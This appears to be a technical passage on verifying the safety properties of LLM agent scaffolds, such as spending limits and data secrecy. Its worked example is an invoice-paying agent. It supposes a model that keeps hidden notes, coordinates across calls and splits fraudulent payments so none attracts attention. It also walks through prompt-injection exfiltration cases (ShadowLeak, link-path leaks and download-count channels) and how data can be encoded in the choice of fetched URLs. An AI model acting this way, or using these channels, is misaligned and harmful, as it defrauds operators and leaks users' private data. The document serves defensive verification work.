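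Programmers often write scaffolds in Python, where a model call is usually a method call on an object, such as `agent.ask(history)`. Strata, a verification project, translates Python into an intermediate language called Laurel. In the translated program, calling a method that Strata had no description of left the object unchanged, which was unsound. If `agent.spent` was 940 before the call, a verifier could prove it was still 940 afterwards, even if `ask` had reset it.

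Strata's *Fix Python->Laurel* (2026) makes the translation havoc either the object or the heap after such a call. The reviewer who approved the change on 21 April 2026 noted that it closes the gap for composite objects, which have fields. Strata's *The Laurel Language* describes the heap as a single map from objects to the values of their fields, so havocking it erases the known facts about every object's fields. Laurel's `modifies` clauses can also name all objects in the heap, which Dafny's cannot.

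### The invoice agent with its total in a file

The invoice agent keeps `spent` in memory. If the program crashes at noon and restarts, `spent` goes back to 0 and the agent can pay another $1,000 in the afternoon. Suppose the company fixes this by keeping the total in a file that survives a crash:

```
action := CallModel(history)
spent := ReadNumber("/work/spent.txt")
if action = Pay(payee, amount) and amount > 0 and spent + amount <= 1000:
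    WriteNumber("/work/spent.txt", spent + amount)
    result := SendPayment(payee, amount)
```

The company has also given the model a code tool for adding up long invoices. The model writes short programs, and the tool runs them on another machine during the call. The tool shares the folder "/work" with the scaffold so that both can open the same spreadsheets.

If `action := *` replaces the call, the earlier proof still works. The verifier treats the number in the file as another variable, which the havoc command does not change, so the invariant paid ≤ spent ≤ 1000 holds after every turn.

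Suppose the agent in the real system has paid out $940 and the file contains 940. During the next call, the code tool writes 0 to the file, and the model then returns a payment of $100. The scaffold reads 0, computes a total of $100 and accepts the payment. The company has now paid $1,040, but the file contains 100, so the scaffold will accept up to $900 more. The tool can reset the file again on any later call, so the agent's daily spending no longer has a limit.

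Every step of the proof is correct, but the proof assumes that nothing writes to the file during the call. Just after the reset, `paid` is 940 and `spent` is 0, so the invariant is false before the guard runs. CBMC's quick-start guide notes that a proof covers only the situations in which its assumptions are true, and advises stating those assumptions clearly to anyone who relies on the proof.

This can happen by accident. The model might write a script that first deletes old files from the working folder, and ReadNumber might return 0 when the file is missing.

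Moving the code tool into the scaffold would not solve the problem either. The reset would then happen between model calls, when the scaffold runs the tool. The proof would need a contract for the tool, and a contract stating that the tool leaves the file unchanged would be just as false.

Applied to the model call, Certora's three summaries lead to different results for the two versions of the program:

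| What may change during the call | Total in memory | Total in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result (NONDET) | S1 proved | S1 proved, although it is false |
| Everything outside the scaffold, but the call pays out no money (HAVOC_ECF) | S1 proved | Proof fails |
| Everything (HAVOC_ALL) | Proof fails | Proof fails |

The file lies outside the scaffold, so under HAVOC_ECF it may contain any number after the call, and a verifier would find the run in which that number drops to 0. NONDET gives the right answer for the in-memory version only because the spending guard in that version reads nothing from outside the scaffold. The HAVOC_ECF row is correct in both columns as long as no other part of the scaffold changes `spent` while the call is pending.

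### Conversation history, containers and memory files

S1 failed because the call could change the file and the guard then relied on the file. Other state around a model call is dangerous under the same two conditions.

The conversation history is often a Python list, and a library that receives the list can add or remove entries. This does not affect S1 in the invoice agent, because no guard reads `history`. It would matter if the program recovered from a crash by adding up the payments recorded there, because a library that replaced old messages with a short summary to save money would lower the total.

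Some state stays with the model provider. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a code execution tool that runs in a container, an isolated environment on the provider's side. If the scaffold sends the container's ID when it continues a paused turn, the files from earlier in the turn are still there. Without the ID, the request runs in a new container without those files. A provider may also store the whole conversation as a session, so that the scaffold sends only an ID and the newest message. This state does not affect S1 as long as the scaffold receives only replies. If the scaffold downloads a file from the container and uses its contents in a guard, the proof must hold for any possible contents.

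The change can also come later than a reader of the conversation might expect. If a reply requests both a tool that the scaffold runs and one that Anthropic runs, Anthropic waits for the scaffold's result and runs its own tool at the start of the next request. Paused code execution also resumes then. A scaffold could therefore inspect the container between two calls, find nothing wrong with a file and send a harmless-looking result, and the file could still change during the second call. The scaffold has to read the file again after that call before relying on it.

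A memory file holds notes that the model keeps for later conversations. The notes are harmless to S1 if only the model uses them. But suppose the company also stores the setting "daily limit: 1000" in that file, and the scaffold reads the limit from there each morning. On Monday the model tidies its notes and changes the limit to 10,000. On Tuesday the guard works as written and lets $10,000 through. A proof that covers one day at a time and assumes a $1,000 limit would miss this because the change happened the day before.

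### Changes while the call is pending

Re-entrancy causes well-known bugs in smart contracts. Suppose a contract's `withdraw` function sends a customer's money and then sets the customer's balance to zero. Sending the money runs the customer's contract, which can call `withdraw` again before the balance changes and collect the money twice. A proof under HAVOC_ECF would miss the theft, because HAVOC_ECF assumes no such second call occurs.

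A scaffold can have the same problem if it uses callbacks, functions that a library runs while the reply is still arriving. For example, a callback might make each payment as soon as the request for it is complete, instead of waiting for the end of the reply. Then `spent` changes during the call, even though the model cannot access the scaffold's memory. Sub-agents, copies of the agent that work on parts of a task in parallel, have a similar effect when they share one counter.

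Whether S1 survives depends on when the guard reads the counter. Suppose a programmer wants to tell the model how much money is left:

```
budget := 1000 - spent
action := CallModel(history + [budget])
if action = Pay(payee, amount) and amount > 0 and amount <= budget:
    spent := spent + amount
    result := SendPayment(payee, amount)
```

This is correct for a single agent with no callbacks, because the new total is at most `spent + budget`, which is 1,000. But suppose two sub-agents share `spent`, which is 500, and start their calls at the same time. Each computes a budget of 500 and accepts a request for $500, bringing the company's total to $1,500.

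After the call, the original guard adds the amount to the current value of `spent`, so it would accept one of the $500 payments and refuse the other. The frame condition "`spent` keeps its value" is still false, but S1 holds because every sub-agent preserves the invariant. To preserve it, the check and the update must run as one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could both read 940, both accept a payment of $60 and bring the total to $1,060. Holding a lock from the check to the update prevents this.

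CBMC's companion tool has an option for values that change while a program is using them. DOKK's *goto-instrument*, a copy of the tool's manual page, gives the example of a function that reads a temperature sensor, checks that the value is in range, and then reads the sensor again to convert the value to Celsius. The temperature may have risen between the two reads. By default, CBMC treats the sensor's variable as changing only when the program writes to it, so it reports successful verification. When the option makes every read return an arbitrary value, CBMC finds the bug.

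The proof of S2 has the same weakness if the code tool can write to "/invoices". The code tool may have started a process that keeps running after the model call returns. After Inside approves a path and before ReadFile opens it, that process could replace an invoice with a link to the payroll file. Even a perfect contract for the model call would not rule this out, because the change happens after the call ends.

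Assuming that a read can return any value can also be too cautious. In another example on the same page, a program timestamps two messages, and the programmer wants to prove that the later message does not have an earlier timestamp. The proof fails if each read of the clock can return anything. It succeeds when the user supplies a model in which the clock advances by between 0 and 100 at each read. For the sub-agents, a comparable assumption would be that `spent` may change during a call but never exceeds 1,000 or falls below `paid`. This assumption would be enough to prove S1 with the original guard, but someone would have to show that every sub-agent and callback satisfies it.

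Comparing the state before and after the call may also miss a change. Frama-C's Eva manual points out that a function can satisfy the clause `assigns \nothing` even if it changes a variable and later restores its old value. Similarly, the code tool could write 0 to the total file and put 940 back before the call returns. An agent running alone would not be affected, but a second sub-agent that read the file in the meantime would find 0 and accept another $1,000 of payments. When several agents run at once, the frame condition therefore has to hold throughout the call.

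Keeping a private copy of the data protects against changes that nobody should make. Certora's harness page describes a similar problem, in which one unknown call can overwrite the stored details of another, and suggests copying them to local variables first. The invoice agent could keep its total in memory and read the file only after a restart, although it would still need to protect the file from the code tool until then. But a copy goes out of date if other agents make legitimate payments during the call. The `budget` variable was also a private copy, and it caused the overspending.

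### A model with a hidden memory

A model may also have state that the scaffold never reads. It could keep notes in a container, or hide a message to itself in the wording of a reply that it later receives in `history`. It could use these notes to carry out a plan, such as requesting fifteen payments of $60 to a fraudulent supplier, so that no single payment attracts attention, and then requesting $100 to use up the rest of the day's limit. Several copies of the model might coordinate through the same notes.

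Havoc covers a model that follows a plan across calls, even though havoc assigns a fresh value at every call and has no memory. "Fresh" means only that the value is unconstrained, not that the values are independent of each other. According to CPROVER's manual, the program may follow any computation that results from any choice of inputs. One possible choice is the exact sequence in the model's plan.

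To see why this works for every plan, let hᵢ be the history at call i and mᵢ the contents of the hidden memory. The model's strategy is then some function f with

(vᵢ, mᵢ₊₁) = f(mᵢ, hᵢ),

where vᵢ is the action it returns. Whatever f is, a run produces a sequence of actions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. The havoc program can choose the same actions in the same order, and the matching argument then keeps the two runs in step, with the same payments. The hidden memory appears nowhere in that argument, so the havoc run does not need to include it.

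With three possible replies and ten turns, for example, there are 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. A model with a perfect memory can choose cleverly among them, but it cannot produce any other sequence. A proof that covers every sequence therefore covers every strategy, including those of several copies working together. The argument depends on P1 and P2, but not on how much the model remembers.

It also makes no assumption about what the model can read. A model that could read `spent` at every moment could always request exactly the amount that remained, but havoc already allows that request. Read access to the scaffold's state therefore doesn't invalidate the proof of a trace property such as S1, though write access can. Secrecy claims such as S3 are different because a model can retain a secret and output it later.

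Hidden memory can last longer than a run. A model with a plan stored in that memory could pay the fraudulent supplier $1,000 on each of 20 working days, or $20,000 in total. S1 would still hold every day because it does not limit monthly spending. To enforce a monthly limit, the company would need a counter that lasts all month, and the proof would treat the month as one run. The model's memory would be no more of a problem for that proof than for the daily one.

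Assumptions stronger than havoc lack this protection. Certora's CONSTANT summary assumes that every call to a given function returns the same result, so it leaves out real runs, as does declaring the model call as a Dafny function.

The hidden state matters when the scaffold reads it other than through the reply. Suppose the model looks up the euro-to-dollar exchange rate and saves it in its notes. This has no effect on S1 if only the model uses the rate. Now suppose the company allows payments in euros, and the scaffold reads the rate from those notes to convert each amount before checking the limit. If the notes contain a rate of 0.01, the guard counts a payment of €5,000 as $50 and accepts it. To cover this case, the proof must havoc both the action and the rate after every call, and it then correctly fails.

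## Actions the provider carries out before the call returns

A server-side tool bypasses the scaffold's guard. The provider runs the tool on its own machines while the scaffold waits, so the effect happens before the reply arrives. By contrast, a false exchange rate in the model's notes does harm only once the scaffold reads it, and every payment still has to pass the guard.

### The provider's loop

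A call with server-side tools starts like any other, with a history and a list of tools. If the model's output asks for a tool that the provider runs, the provider does not return control to the scaffold. It runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and lets the model continue, possibly to ask for another tool. In outline, the provider's side looks like this:

```
CallModel(history, tools):
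    record := []
    repeat:
        output := Model(history + record)
        record := record + [output]
        if output asks for a server-side tool:
            record := record + [RunOnProvider(output)]
        else:
            return record
```

The provider runs the same loop as the invoice agent, but without the company's guards. The scaffold's code resumes only at `return`, possibly after many searches. Google's *Using tools with Gemini API* describes Google's built-in tools the same way, with the entire process taking place within a single request.

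A search tool sends a query to a search engine, and a fetch tool requests the page at a given address. A code tool runs programs the model has written. A remote connector passes requests to another organisation's service, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a service publish a list of tools and run them on request.

Connectors have the widest reach, because they can do whatever the connected service offers. OpenAI warns developers that remote MCP servers can let a model send data and take action in outside services. In its Agents API, which runs the whole agent loop for the developer, OpenAI finds the server's tools, calls them and passes the results to the agent. The application does not need to handle each call, according to OpenAI's *MCP connections*. Google described a similar arrangement in July 2026 in *Expanding Managed Agents in Gemini API*. Built-in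 tools run automatically on the server, but when the model calls a custom function, the interaction waits until the developer's own program has run it.

The reply normally includes a record of what the provider did, but the level of detail varies. The table is based on Anthropic's *Tool reference* and server tools page, OpenAI's guides to web search and remote servers, and Google's page on combining tools, as they stood between September and December 2026.

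| Provider | Tools it can run during the call | What the reply records |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Web search, web fetch, code execution, MCP connector | Each request with its arguments, and its result |
| OpenAI | Web search, file search, remote MCP servers, code in hosted containers | For MCP, arguments and output; for searches, usually but not always the queries, plus a full list of pages if the scaffold asks for it |
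| Google | Search, Maps, URL Context (page fetching), File Search, code execution | Search queries and the addresses of fetched pages; for File Search, neither the request nor the result |

A scaffold can also stream the reply, receiving it piece by piece as the model produces it. In Anthropic's example for its fetch tool, the address arrives first, the stream pauses while the fetch runs, and then the page arrives. The scaffold receives these pieces as they arrive, but Anthropic runs the fetch without waiting for the scaffold to approve it.

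### Payments and reads that no guard checks

If the property mentions anything that a server-side tool does, premise P3 is false, and so is effect exclusivity.

Suppose the company connects the model to an online payment service to look up incoming transfers, and the connector also includes a tool for sending money. The agent has paid out $940 through SendPayment when, during the next call, the model generates a request to pay $500 with the connector's tool. The provider forwards the request and the service pays. The company has now spent $1,440, while `spent` still holds 940. The hand proof of S1 goes through unchanged, because it covers only payments the scaffold makes. A connector to the company's shared drive could break S2 in the same way, by reading the payroll without Inside running.

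The scaffold can search the returned record for payments and add them to `spent`. Here it would find the $500, refuse every further payment that day and alert someone. That limits the damage, but S1 has already failed.

The check also depends on the provider's own record of events. Metere's runtime check does not help here, because the traffic starts on the provider's machines and the company has no independent observation to compare with that record.

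### Server tools left pending

When Anthropic holds back a server-side request because the same reply also calls one of the scaffold's tools, the scaffold sees the request before it runs. Anthropic says no special marker identifies this state, so the scaffold has to recognize a pending fetch by its lack of a matching result.

If a fetch is still pending when the call returns, a guard can check its address. If the address is unacceptable, the scaffold can prevent the fetch by abandoning the conversation. It cannot remove the fetch tool and continue, because Anthropic rejects that request with an error. But a fetch that the model requests without any other tool request normally runs immediately, and the model chooses how to combine its requests. A proof therefore cannot rely on a guard that sees only pending fetches.

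Approving a pending fetch also gives little assurance about what the next call will do. Suppose a reply asks the scaffold to read the customer file and asks Anthropic to fetch the tax office's home page. Both requests look harmless. The scaffold reads the file and sends its contents in the next call, and Anthropic then fetches the home page. The model chose that address before it saw the file's contents, so this fetch reveals nothing about them. The model then continues within the same call with the customer file in its history, and can fetch more pages before the scaffold regains control.

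### How a tool that only reads can send

Read strictly, S3 fails as soon as the scaffold sends the customer file to a hosted model, because the provider is another company. If S3 instead means that nobody except the provider obtains the contents, a fetch tool can still violate it, even though the tool only reads pages. To read a page, the provider has to send the page's address to the website, whose owner can log it. OpenAI gives the example of a web page that instructs the model to look up a customer and put the customer's email address in a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the email address, even if the customer database permits only reads.

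A model that can write URLs freely can send a lot of data in one request. In June 2026, Anthropic's fetch tool accepted URLs of up to 250 characters. If the model can choose 200 of those characters from a set of 64, one URL carries 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, which is enough for a customer's name, address and account number.

In September 2025, the security company Radware published *ShadowLeak*, which describes such a leak from ChatGPT's Deep Research. This agent writes reports from online sources and, if the user connects them, private accounts. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to the agent. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message and opened a web address containing them. The final version of the attack succeeded in all repeated tests.

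The user did not have to click anything, and the request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on an employer's network could not detect it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware sells protection against such attacks, but OpenAI's acknowledgement supports the finding.

One remedy is to stop the model from writing new addresses. In June 2026, Anthropic's fetch tool accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, in a user's message, the result of a tool the scaffold ran, or earlier search and fetch results. Under this rule, the model cannot write a customer's name into a new address, but it can still convey information through its choice of which existing address to fetch.

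Suppose a fraudster's invoice contains 26 links to different pages of one website. Once the scaffold has read the invoice and sent its text to the model, the rule permits fetching any of them. The site's owner can see which link the model chose, so each fetch conveys up to log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits, or one letter of the alphabet. With five fetches, or about 23.5 bits, the model could spell the first five letters of a customer's name. A ten-digit account number needs log2(10^10) ≈ 33.2 bits, so eight fetches are enough.

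These fetches would not look like a breach in the returned record, because each one goes to a permitted address and a model that was only checking the invoice might have fetched the same pages in the same order. Even detecting a breach afterwards is therefore unreliable for S3.

Ayush Paul showed in July 2026 that this works on a real product. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that Anthropic's Claude chat remembers facts about its users and could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website of linked pages, and the path Claude took through them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

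In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb counts 27 links on each of Paul's pages, or 4.75 bits per fetch, and estimates the whole leak at 30 fetches and 143 bits. The arithmetic is right, but the number of fetches is a rough guess. Anthropic's fix covers links on fetched pages, but links in a document that the scaffold reads, such as the invoice, reach the conversation by a different route, which the June rule for developers also permitted.

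### What domain lists, use limits and fixed addresses bound

If the model can choose among m addresses and make at most n fetches, the number of possible sequences is

1 + m + m² + … + mⁿ,

where the first term stands for making no fetch at all. The base-2 logarithm of this number limits what the requests can convey, leaving aside their timing. For 26 links and five fetches, it is about 23.6 bits, slightly more than before because stopping early is also a choice.

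An allowed-domain list determines which websites receive requests, but it may leave m very large. Anthropic says its fetch tool compares only the domain, so the list cannot restrict the tool to one section of a site. An entry for a domain also admits all its subdomains. OpenAI lets developers list up to 100 domains for web search. Such a list protects S3 only if no outsider can learn which pages on those domains the model requested.

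MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), published on 23 June as CVE-2026-54316, is the official record of a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent that could expose data to outsiders. It explains that the agent had approved huggingface.co in advance, a site where anyone can publish AI models and which counts how often each one is downloaded. An attacker who could get text into the agent's conversation could direct it to request files from the attacker's own pages, and then read the data from the download counts without access to the site's logs.

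The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. dyb writes that the fix removed the site from the list of approved domains. MITRE's record rates the flaw as medium severity and lists no known exploitation. The record places the flaw in the Claude Code program, so the flaw is not evidence about server-side tools in particular, but a provider's domain list can have the same weakness.

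A counter conveys less information than a log because it does not record the order of requests. Five downloads spread over 26 counters can produce 142,506 different sets of totals, or about 17.1 bits, compared with 23.5 bits with a log. An attacker who checks the counters after every download recovers the order.

Use limits bound n, the number of fetches. Anthropic's `max_uses` setting limits the fetches in one request, and in June 2026 it had no default. If the company sets it to 5 and the agent makes 40 calls a day, the model can still make 200 fetches a day, which can carry about 940 bits if each fetch chooses among 26 links. The scaffold therefore also needs to limit the number of calls. Use limits help little if the model can write addresses freely, because five such addresses on an allowed domain could carry 6,000 bits.

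Fixed addresses reduce m. dyb suggests sending all outgoing requests through a gateway that removes any part of the address the agent has chosen. With only one permitted page and at most five fetches, the model can signal only through the number of fetches, which has six possible values (zero to five), or about 2.6 bits. Under this restriction, the agent can no longer follow links or move through documentation with several pages. S3 still does not follow, because it allows no leak at all.

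A website receives no request when a tool reads a stored copy of its page, but tools that use stored copies may still request live pages. OpenAI offers a stored-copy mode for web search, but the older preview versions of the tool ignore the setting and use the live web. Google's page-fetching tool looks in Google's index first and requests the live page if it finds no copy there, according to Google Cloud's *URL context*. A page too new for the index can still receive a request.

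### Switching the tools off or running them in the scaffold

The simplest sound option is to leave server-side tools out of every request. According to OpenAI, doing this in its Agents API turns off built-in web search, and asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it back on. The scaffold builds the list of tools, so a verifier can prove from the scaffold's code that no request includes a server-side tool.

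Settings other than the tool list may also matter. OpenAI has a search model for its older Chat Completions interface that always searches the web before answering, so the proof has to cover the choice of model too. According to OpenAI's overview of tools, the Agents API also has a feature, on by default, that lets the model write JavaScript to coordinate its tool calls. The developer has to check such defaults before relying on an empty tool list.

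If the agent needs the web, the scaffold can fetch the pages itself. The company adds an action Fetch(name) and stores the permitted addresses in a table called PAGES, which the model cannot change:

```
if action = Fetch(name) and name in PAGES and not seen_customers:
    result := HttpGet(PAGES[name])
```

The scaffold sets `seen_customers` to true just before it reads the customer file, and never resets it. Havoc may produce any name on any turn, but the verifier can still prove that no fetch happens after the agent has read the file. This trace property prevents the scaffold's fetches in that run from carrying the contents. A model with a hidden memory could keep the contents until the next morning, so the flag must last as long as that memory. The flag does not cover other effects, such as payments, whose amounts could also carry information.

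OpenAI recommends a similar separation for its hosted tools. The first request has only web search enabled and collects public facts. The scaffold passes those facts to a second request that can access only the internal customer records. This protects the records as long as nothing from the second request enters a later request with web access.

The provider can keep running a remote connector if the scaffold approves each request in advance. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it shares data with a remote MCP server, and each approval covers one tool call. The scaffold receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can treat a payment through the connector like a Pay action. It checks the amount against the limit, adds it to `spent` and then approves the request. A developer can turn approvals off, so the proof must include that setting.

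### Letting the call make requests in the proof

If the provider runs the tools without asking, the stand-in for the call has to include their effects. For a fetch tool, it could look like this:

```
repeat any number of times from 0 to max_uses:
    request := *
    assume Permitted(request)
    web_log := web_log + [request]
action := *
```

The `assume` command makes the verifier ignore runs in which the condition is false. Permitted describes the requests that the provider's settings allow, such as fetches from the tax office's website. The proof must then hold for every sequence of permitted requests and every value the call could return after it.

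The company can prove that the agent contacts no website except the tax office's, because every entry in `web_log` satisfies Permitted. It cannot prove S3, because the contract lets the model choose among requests after it has received the customer file.

For the payment connector, the requests would include payments, and the proof would have to add them to `paid`. S1 then fails unless the settings rule out payments. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting can limit the model to the connector's lookup tools. Alternatively, the payment service might enforce its own limit. If it stops the connector at $200 a day and the scaffold's guard stops at $800, the total cannot exceed $1,000.

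The contract must also cover requests left pending by an earlier call. If the scaffold changes the domain list between calls, a cautious contract permits anything that the old or the new list allows.

### What the company must trust the provider to enforce

The `assume` line is a claim about the provider's software, which the company cannot inspect. The company has to trust that the provider runs only the tools the company has enabled, and applies filters and limits to every request, including requests from code the model has written. Such requests matter because, as Anthropic explains, the newer versions of its search and fetch tools use code execution internally. If the scaffold approves a connector request, the provider must send exactly the approved arguments, and only once.

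A provider's restriction that sometimes fails cannot justify an `assume`, even if it stops most attacks. Willison points out that Anthropic's address rule blocks invented addresses deterministically, whether or not an attacker has persuaded the model. But Radware found that OpenAI's restrictions on suspicious addresses did not apply consistently and that repeated attempts could get past them.

A deterministic rule can still have gaps. In the Claude Code flaw, requests to the approved site bypassed even the restrictions users had placed on the agent's tools. Similar letters from different alphabets can also create gaps in domain filters, and Anthropic warns that a Cyrillic "а" can make a false amazon.com look like the real one. Anthropic also acknowledges that its fetch tool still carries some risk of leaks, and suggests disabling it where that is a concern.

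Rules and tools also change after the proof is finished. Most of Anthropic's tools have dated versions, so a scaffold can keep requesting the version the company reviewed. Tools on an MCP server are less stable because, as OpenAI cautions, the server's operator may change what they do without warning. If a lookup tool could later send money, Permitted would become false even though the scaffold and its proof had not changed.

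## Calls that fail, stop early or never return

A provider can enforce all its own rules and still fail to deliver a usable reply. Its servers may run out of capacity, the connection may drop, or the model may refuse the task. The hand proof of S1 assumes that every call ends with one of the three actions, but a real call can end in something else or never end.

### Partial and total correctness

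A program is *partially correct* if its result meets the requirement whenever it finishes, and *totally correct* if it also always finishes. The triple {p} f {q} expresses partial correctness, because q has to hold only if f finishes. A program that loops forever therefore satisfies every such triple, even one where q is always false.

The command `action := *` always finishes. A havoc contract therefore leaves the returned value open but implicitly assumes that the call returns, and termination is what total correctness adds to partial correctness. If the company limits the agent to 50 turns a day and the tools always finish, a verifier can prove that the havoc program always finishes. The real agent may still hang on its first model call, so only partial correctness carries over to it.

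Moon and Varshney make the same assumption, because their oracle is a function that returns an action for every history. Their theorem covers only infinite traces, so it does not directly apply to a run that gets stuck at a call that never returns. But every state has a step for every action, so we can extend the stuck run with arbitrary actions. The theorem applies to the extended run, so its safety condition holds at every step before the stuck call.

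Partial correctness alone is too weak for S1. A program that pays out $5,000 and then waits forever is partially correct for the requirement "at the end, no more than $1,000 has left the account", because it never reaches the end. The hand proof excludes this program because the proof's invariant limits `paid` throughout the run.

### The outcomes that current interfaces produce

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven labels that show why a reply ended. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* and Anthropic's *Streaming messages* describe requests that fail before or during the reply. A scaffold that calls a Claude model has to deal with at least these outcomes:

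| Outcome | What the scaffold receives |
|---|---|
| Normal end | The label `end_turn` or `stop_sequence`, sometimes with no content |
| Tool request | The label `tool_use`, with the tool's name and arguments |
| Refusal | The label `refusal`, in a response with the success code 200 |
| Reply cut at a length limit | The label `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded`, possibly with half a tool request |
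| Paused turn | The label `pause_turn`, by default after ten rounds of server-side tools |
| Rate limit or overload | Error code 429 or 529 and no reply |
| Broken stream | The success code 200, part of a reply, then an error |
| Failed server-side tool | An error code inside an otherwise successful response |

A scaffold that checks only for HTTP status code 200 would treat a refusal as an ordinary reply and miss a failed search. In September 2025, Anthropic listed five errors that its web search tool reports inside a successful response, including one for a model that has used up its searches.

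Other providers divide the outcomes differently. OpenAI's reference page *Cancel a response* lists 19 error codes and two reasons for an incomplete reply (the token limit and a content filter). In OpenAI's format, a refusal is an item inside the message. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* includes a label for an invalid function call. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, also has a label for a tool call in a request that enabled no tools.

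The label can also be wrong or missing. Anthropic describes replies that are labeled as tool requests but contain none. Its coding agent then asks again up to two times. In *Gemini-3.6-flash returns HTTP 200 with no final text*, a developer reports successful responses from Google that contained neither a reply nor a reason for stopping.

P1 requires every one of these outcomes to have a place in the declared type. For the invoice agent, the type could be:

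```
Outcome = Act(action) | Refused | CutOff | Paused | Failed | TimedOut | Other
```

The verifier then replaces the call with `outcome := *`, and the scaffold runs its guards only in the Act case. The type needs Other because providers extend their lists of error types and stream events, and Anthropic warns that it may add to both. The simplest scaffold stops for the day on any outcome except Act. This adds one case to the proof of S1, and no money moves in that case.

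If the type omits an outcome, the proof doesn't cover the code that handles it. Suppose the company wants to pay its rent even when the provider is down, so a programmer adds an exception handler that sends the landlord $300 without checking `spent`. In the original havoc program, the call never throws an exception, so the verifier treats the handler as unreachable and accepts S1. If the agent has already paid $940, one rate-limit error brings the total to $1,240. With Failed in the type, the handler is reachable and the proof correctly fails.

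PocketFlow's verified version has the same gap. If the Python code that supplies its actions throws an exception, the theorem does not cover what happens next.

If a reply is cut off in the middle of a tool request, Anthropic advises calling the model again with a higher token limit. A lenient parser might instead fill in the missing amount with a default. As with other parsing mistakes, S1 would still hold, but the agent could pay a supplier the wrong amount.

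Anthropic suggests trying another of its models after a refusal, and the proof already covers this. A paused turn needs more attention because continuing it is a new call, which can run more server-side tools. Anthropic recommends capping the number of continuations. The sample code on its stop-reasons page allows five requests, so one turn could include 50 rounds of tools.

A single call in the scaffold's code may also send several requests. Anthropic's client library, which many scaffolds use, retries connection errors, rate limits and server errors up to twice by default. If `max_uses` permits five web fetches per request and the connection fails each time after they have run, one call can cause 15 fetches. A contract that allows only `max_uses` fetches per call would be too narrow.

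### When the whole program waits

Some calls return neither a reply nor an error. In background mode, a job runs while the scaffold checks on it. A developer reported in *Responses API (2026)* that OpenAI accepted background requests that included a file, then left them "in progress" for more than 90 minutes.

S1 still holds if a call hangs and the whole program waits, because some havoc run makes the same payments up to that call, and S1 holds at every point in that run. The same argument works for any property whose violation no later event can undo. A contract that allows a call never to return cannot guarantee that the agent finishes its task.

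The argument fails if waiting causes something to happen. Most scaffolds, for example, use a timeout, which ends the wait and starts another branch of the program. That branch needs the same proof as any other, and any payment in it needs the same guard.

A timeout may also leave the provider's work running. OpenAI explains that a background response continues after the connection drops so that the scaffold can reconnect. Even an explicit cancellation may not stop the work. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, described cancelling a request within a second and seeing its status change to "cancelled", then to "completed" a few minutes later. This is one user's report, but a proof can assume that cancelled work has stopped only if the provider guarantees it.

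A call that can cause effects may still cause them after the program stops waiting for it. In *Responses API background mode*, Mark G. (2026) advised developers whose requests had stuck in OpenAI's queue after an outage to send the same content again. That is reasonable if the call only produces text, although the developer may pay for it twice. But if the call can use a payment connector, both requests might eventually run and each make a payment. The contract must therefore allow for an abandoned call's effects to occur at any later time, including during the next call.

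If a sub-agent locks the spending total before its model call and then hangs, every other sub-agent that needs the lock has to wait, so the work stops even though S1 still holds. To avoid this, programmers often use a *lease*, a lock that expires after a set time.

Suppose the total in the file is 940. One sub-agent takes a ten-minute lease, reads the total and calls the model, which takes 12 minutes to reply. When the lease expires, a second sub-agent takes it, pays $60 and writes 1,000 to the file. The first sub-agent then receives its reply, which also requests a $60 payment. It checks this against the 940 it read earlier and pays, which brings the total to $1,060.

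If the program takes the lease and reads the total only after the reply arrives, the model's delay no longer matters in this example. The program can still stall between the check and the payment. To close that gap, the payment service would have to refuse requests made under an expired lease.

A monitoring program can cause a larger overspend. Suppose it starts a new copy of the agent whenever the old one has produced no output for an hour. The old copy keeps its total in memory and has paid $940 when a call hangs. The new copy starts with `spent` at 0 and pays $1,000. The old copy then receives its reply, a request for $60, and pays that too. Each copy has stayed within its own limit, but the company has paid $2,000. The monitor has to stop the old copy before starting the new one, and give the new one a saved total.

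### A lost reply and a second payment

A call can take effect even when the caller gets an error. In *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a thread on LiveKit's developer forum, an agent told its user that it had failed to create calendar events. The log showed a timeout, but the events were in the calendar. A sender that gets no reply cannot tell whether the request was lost, the service failed before acting, or the service acted and its reply was lost.

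This kind of ambiguous failure can break S1 even if a guard checks every payment. Suppose that for each payment, the scaffold checks the limit, adds the amount to `spent`, and then approves the payment in advance through the provider's connector. Its client library resends failed requests, and the provider does not detect repeated approvals.

| Event | `spent` | `paid` |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests a payment of $600, and the scaffold approves it | 600 | 0 |
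| The provider forwards the request, and the payment service pays | 600 | 600 |
| The connection drops, so the scaffold's library sees only an error | 600 | 600 |
| The library resends the approval, and the service pays again | 600 | 1,200 |
| The reply arrives and reports one payment of $600 | 600 | 1,200 |

S1 has failed, with the total at $1,200. The guard worked as written, but it ran only once for two payments. If the reply had been lost again, a second retry could have raised the total to $1,800.

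The original invoice agent is safer because it raises `spent` before it sends a payment and never lowers it. Suppose its SendPayment transfers $600 but reports an error. If the model requests the payment again, the guard computes a total of $1,200 and rejects it. If a programmer changed the agent to subtract the amount after every error, so that failed payments do not use up the limit, the counter would return to 0 and the guard would accept the repeated payment.

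A contract for SendPayment can expose this bug by separating what happened from what the scaffold learns:

```
sent := *;  report := *
assume sent = 0 or sent = amount
assume report = Paid implies sent = amount
assume report = Rejected implies sent = 0
paid := paid + sent
```

The report can also be Unknown, and then `sent` may have either value. A verifier will accept a scaffold that lowers `spent` after Rejected, but not one that lowers it after Unknown.

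The same distinction applies when a scaffold counts payments from the provider's record. Anthropic's *MCP connector* describes an `is_error` field in each tool result. A payment with that field set to true may still have gone through, so the scaffold should count it unless the payment service confirms that it didn't.

### Making retries safe

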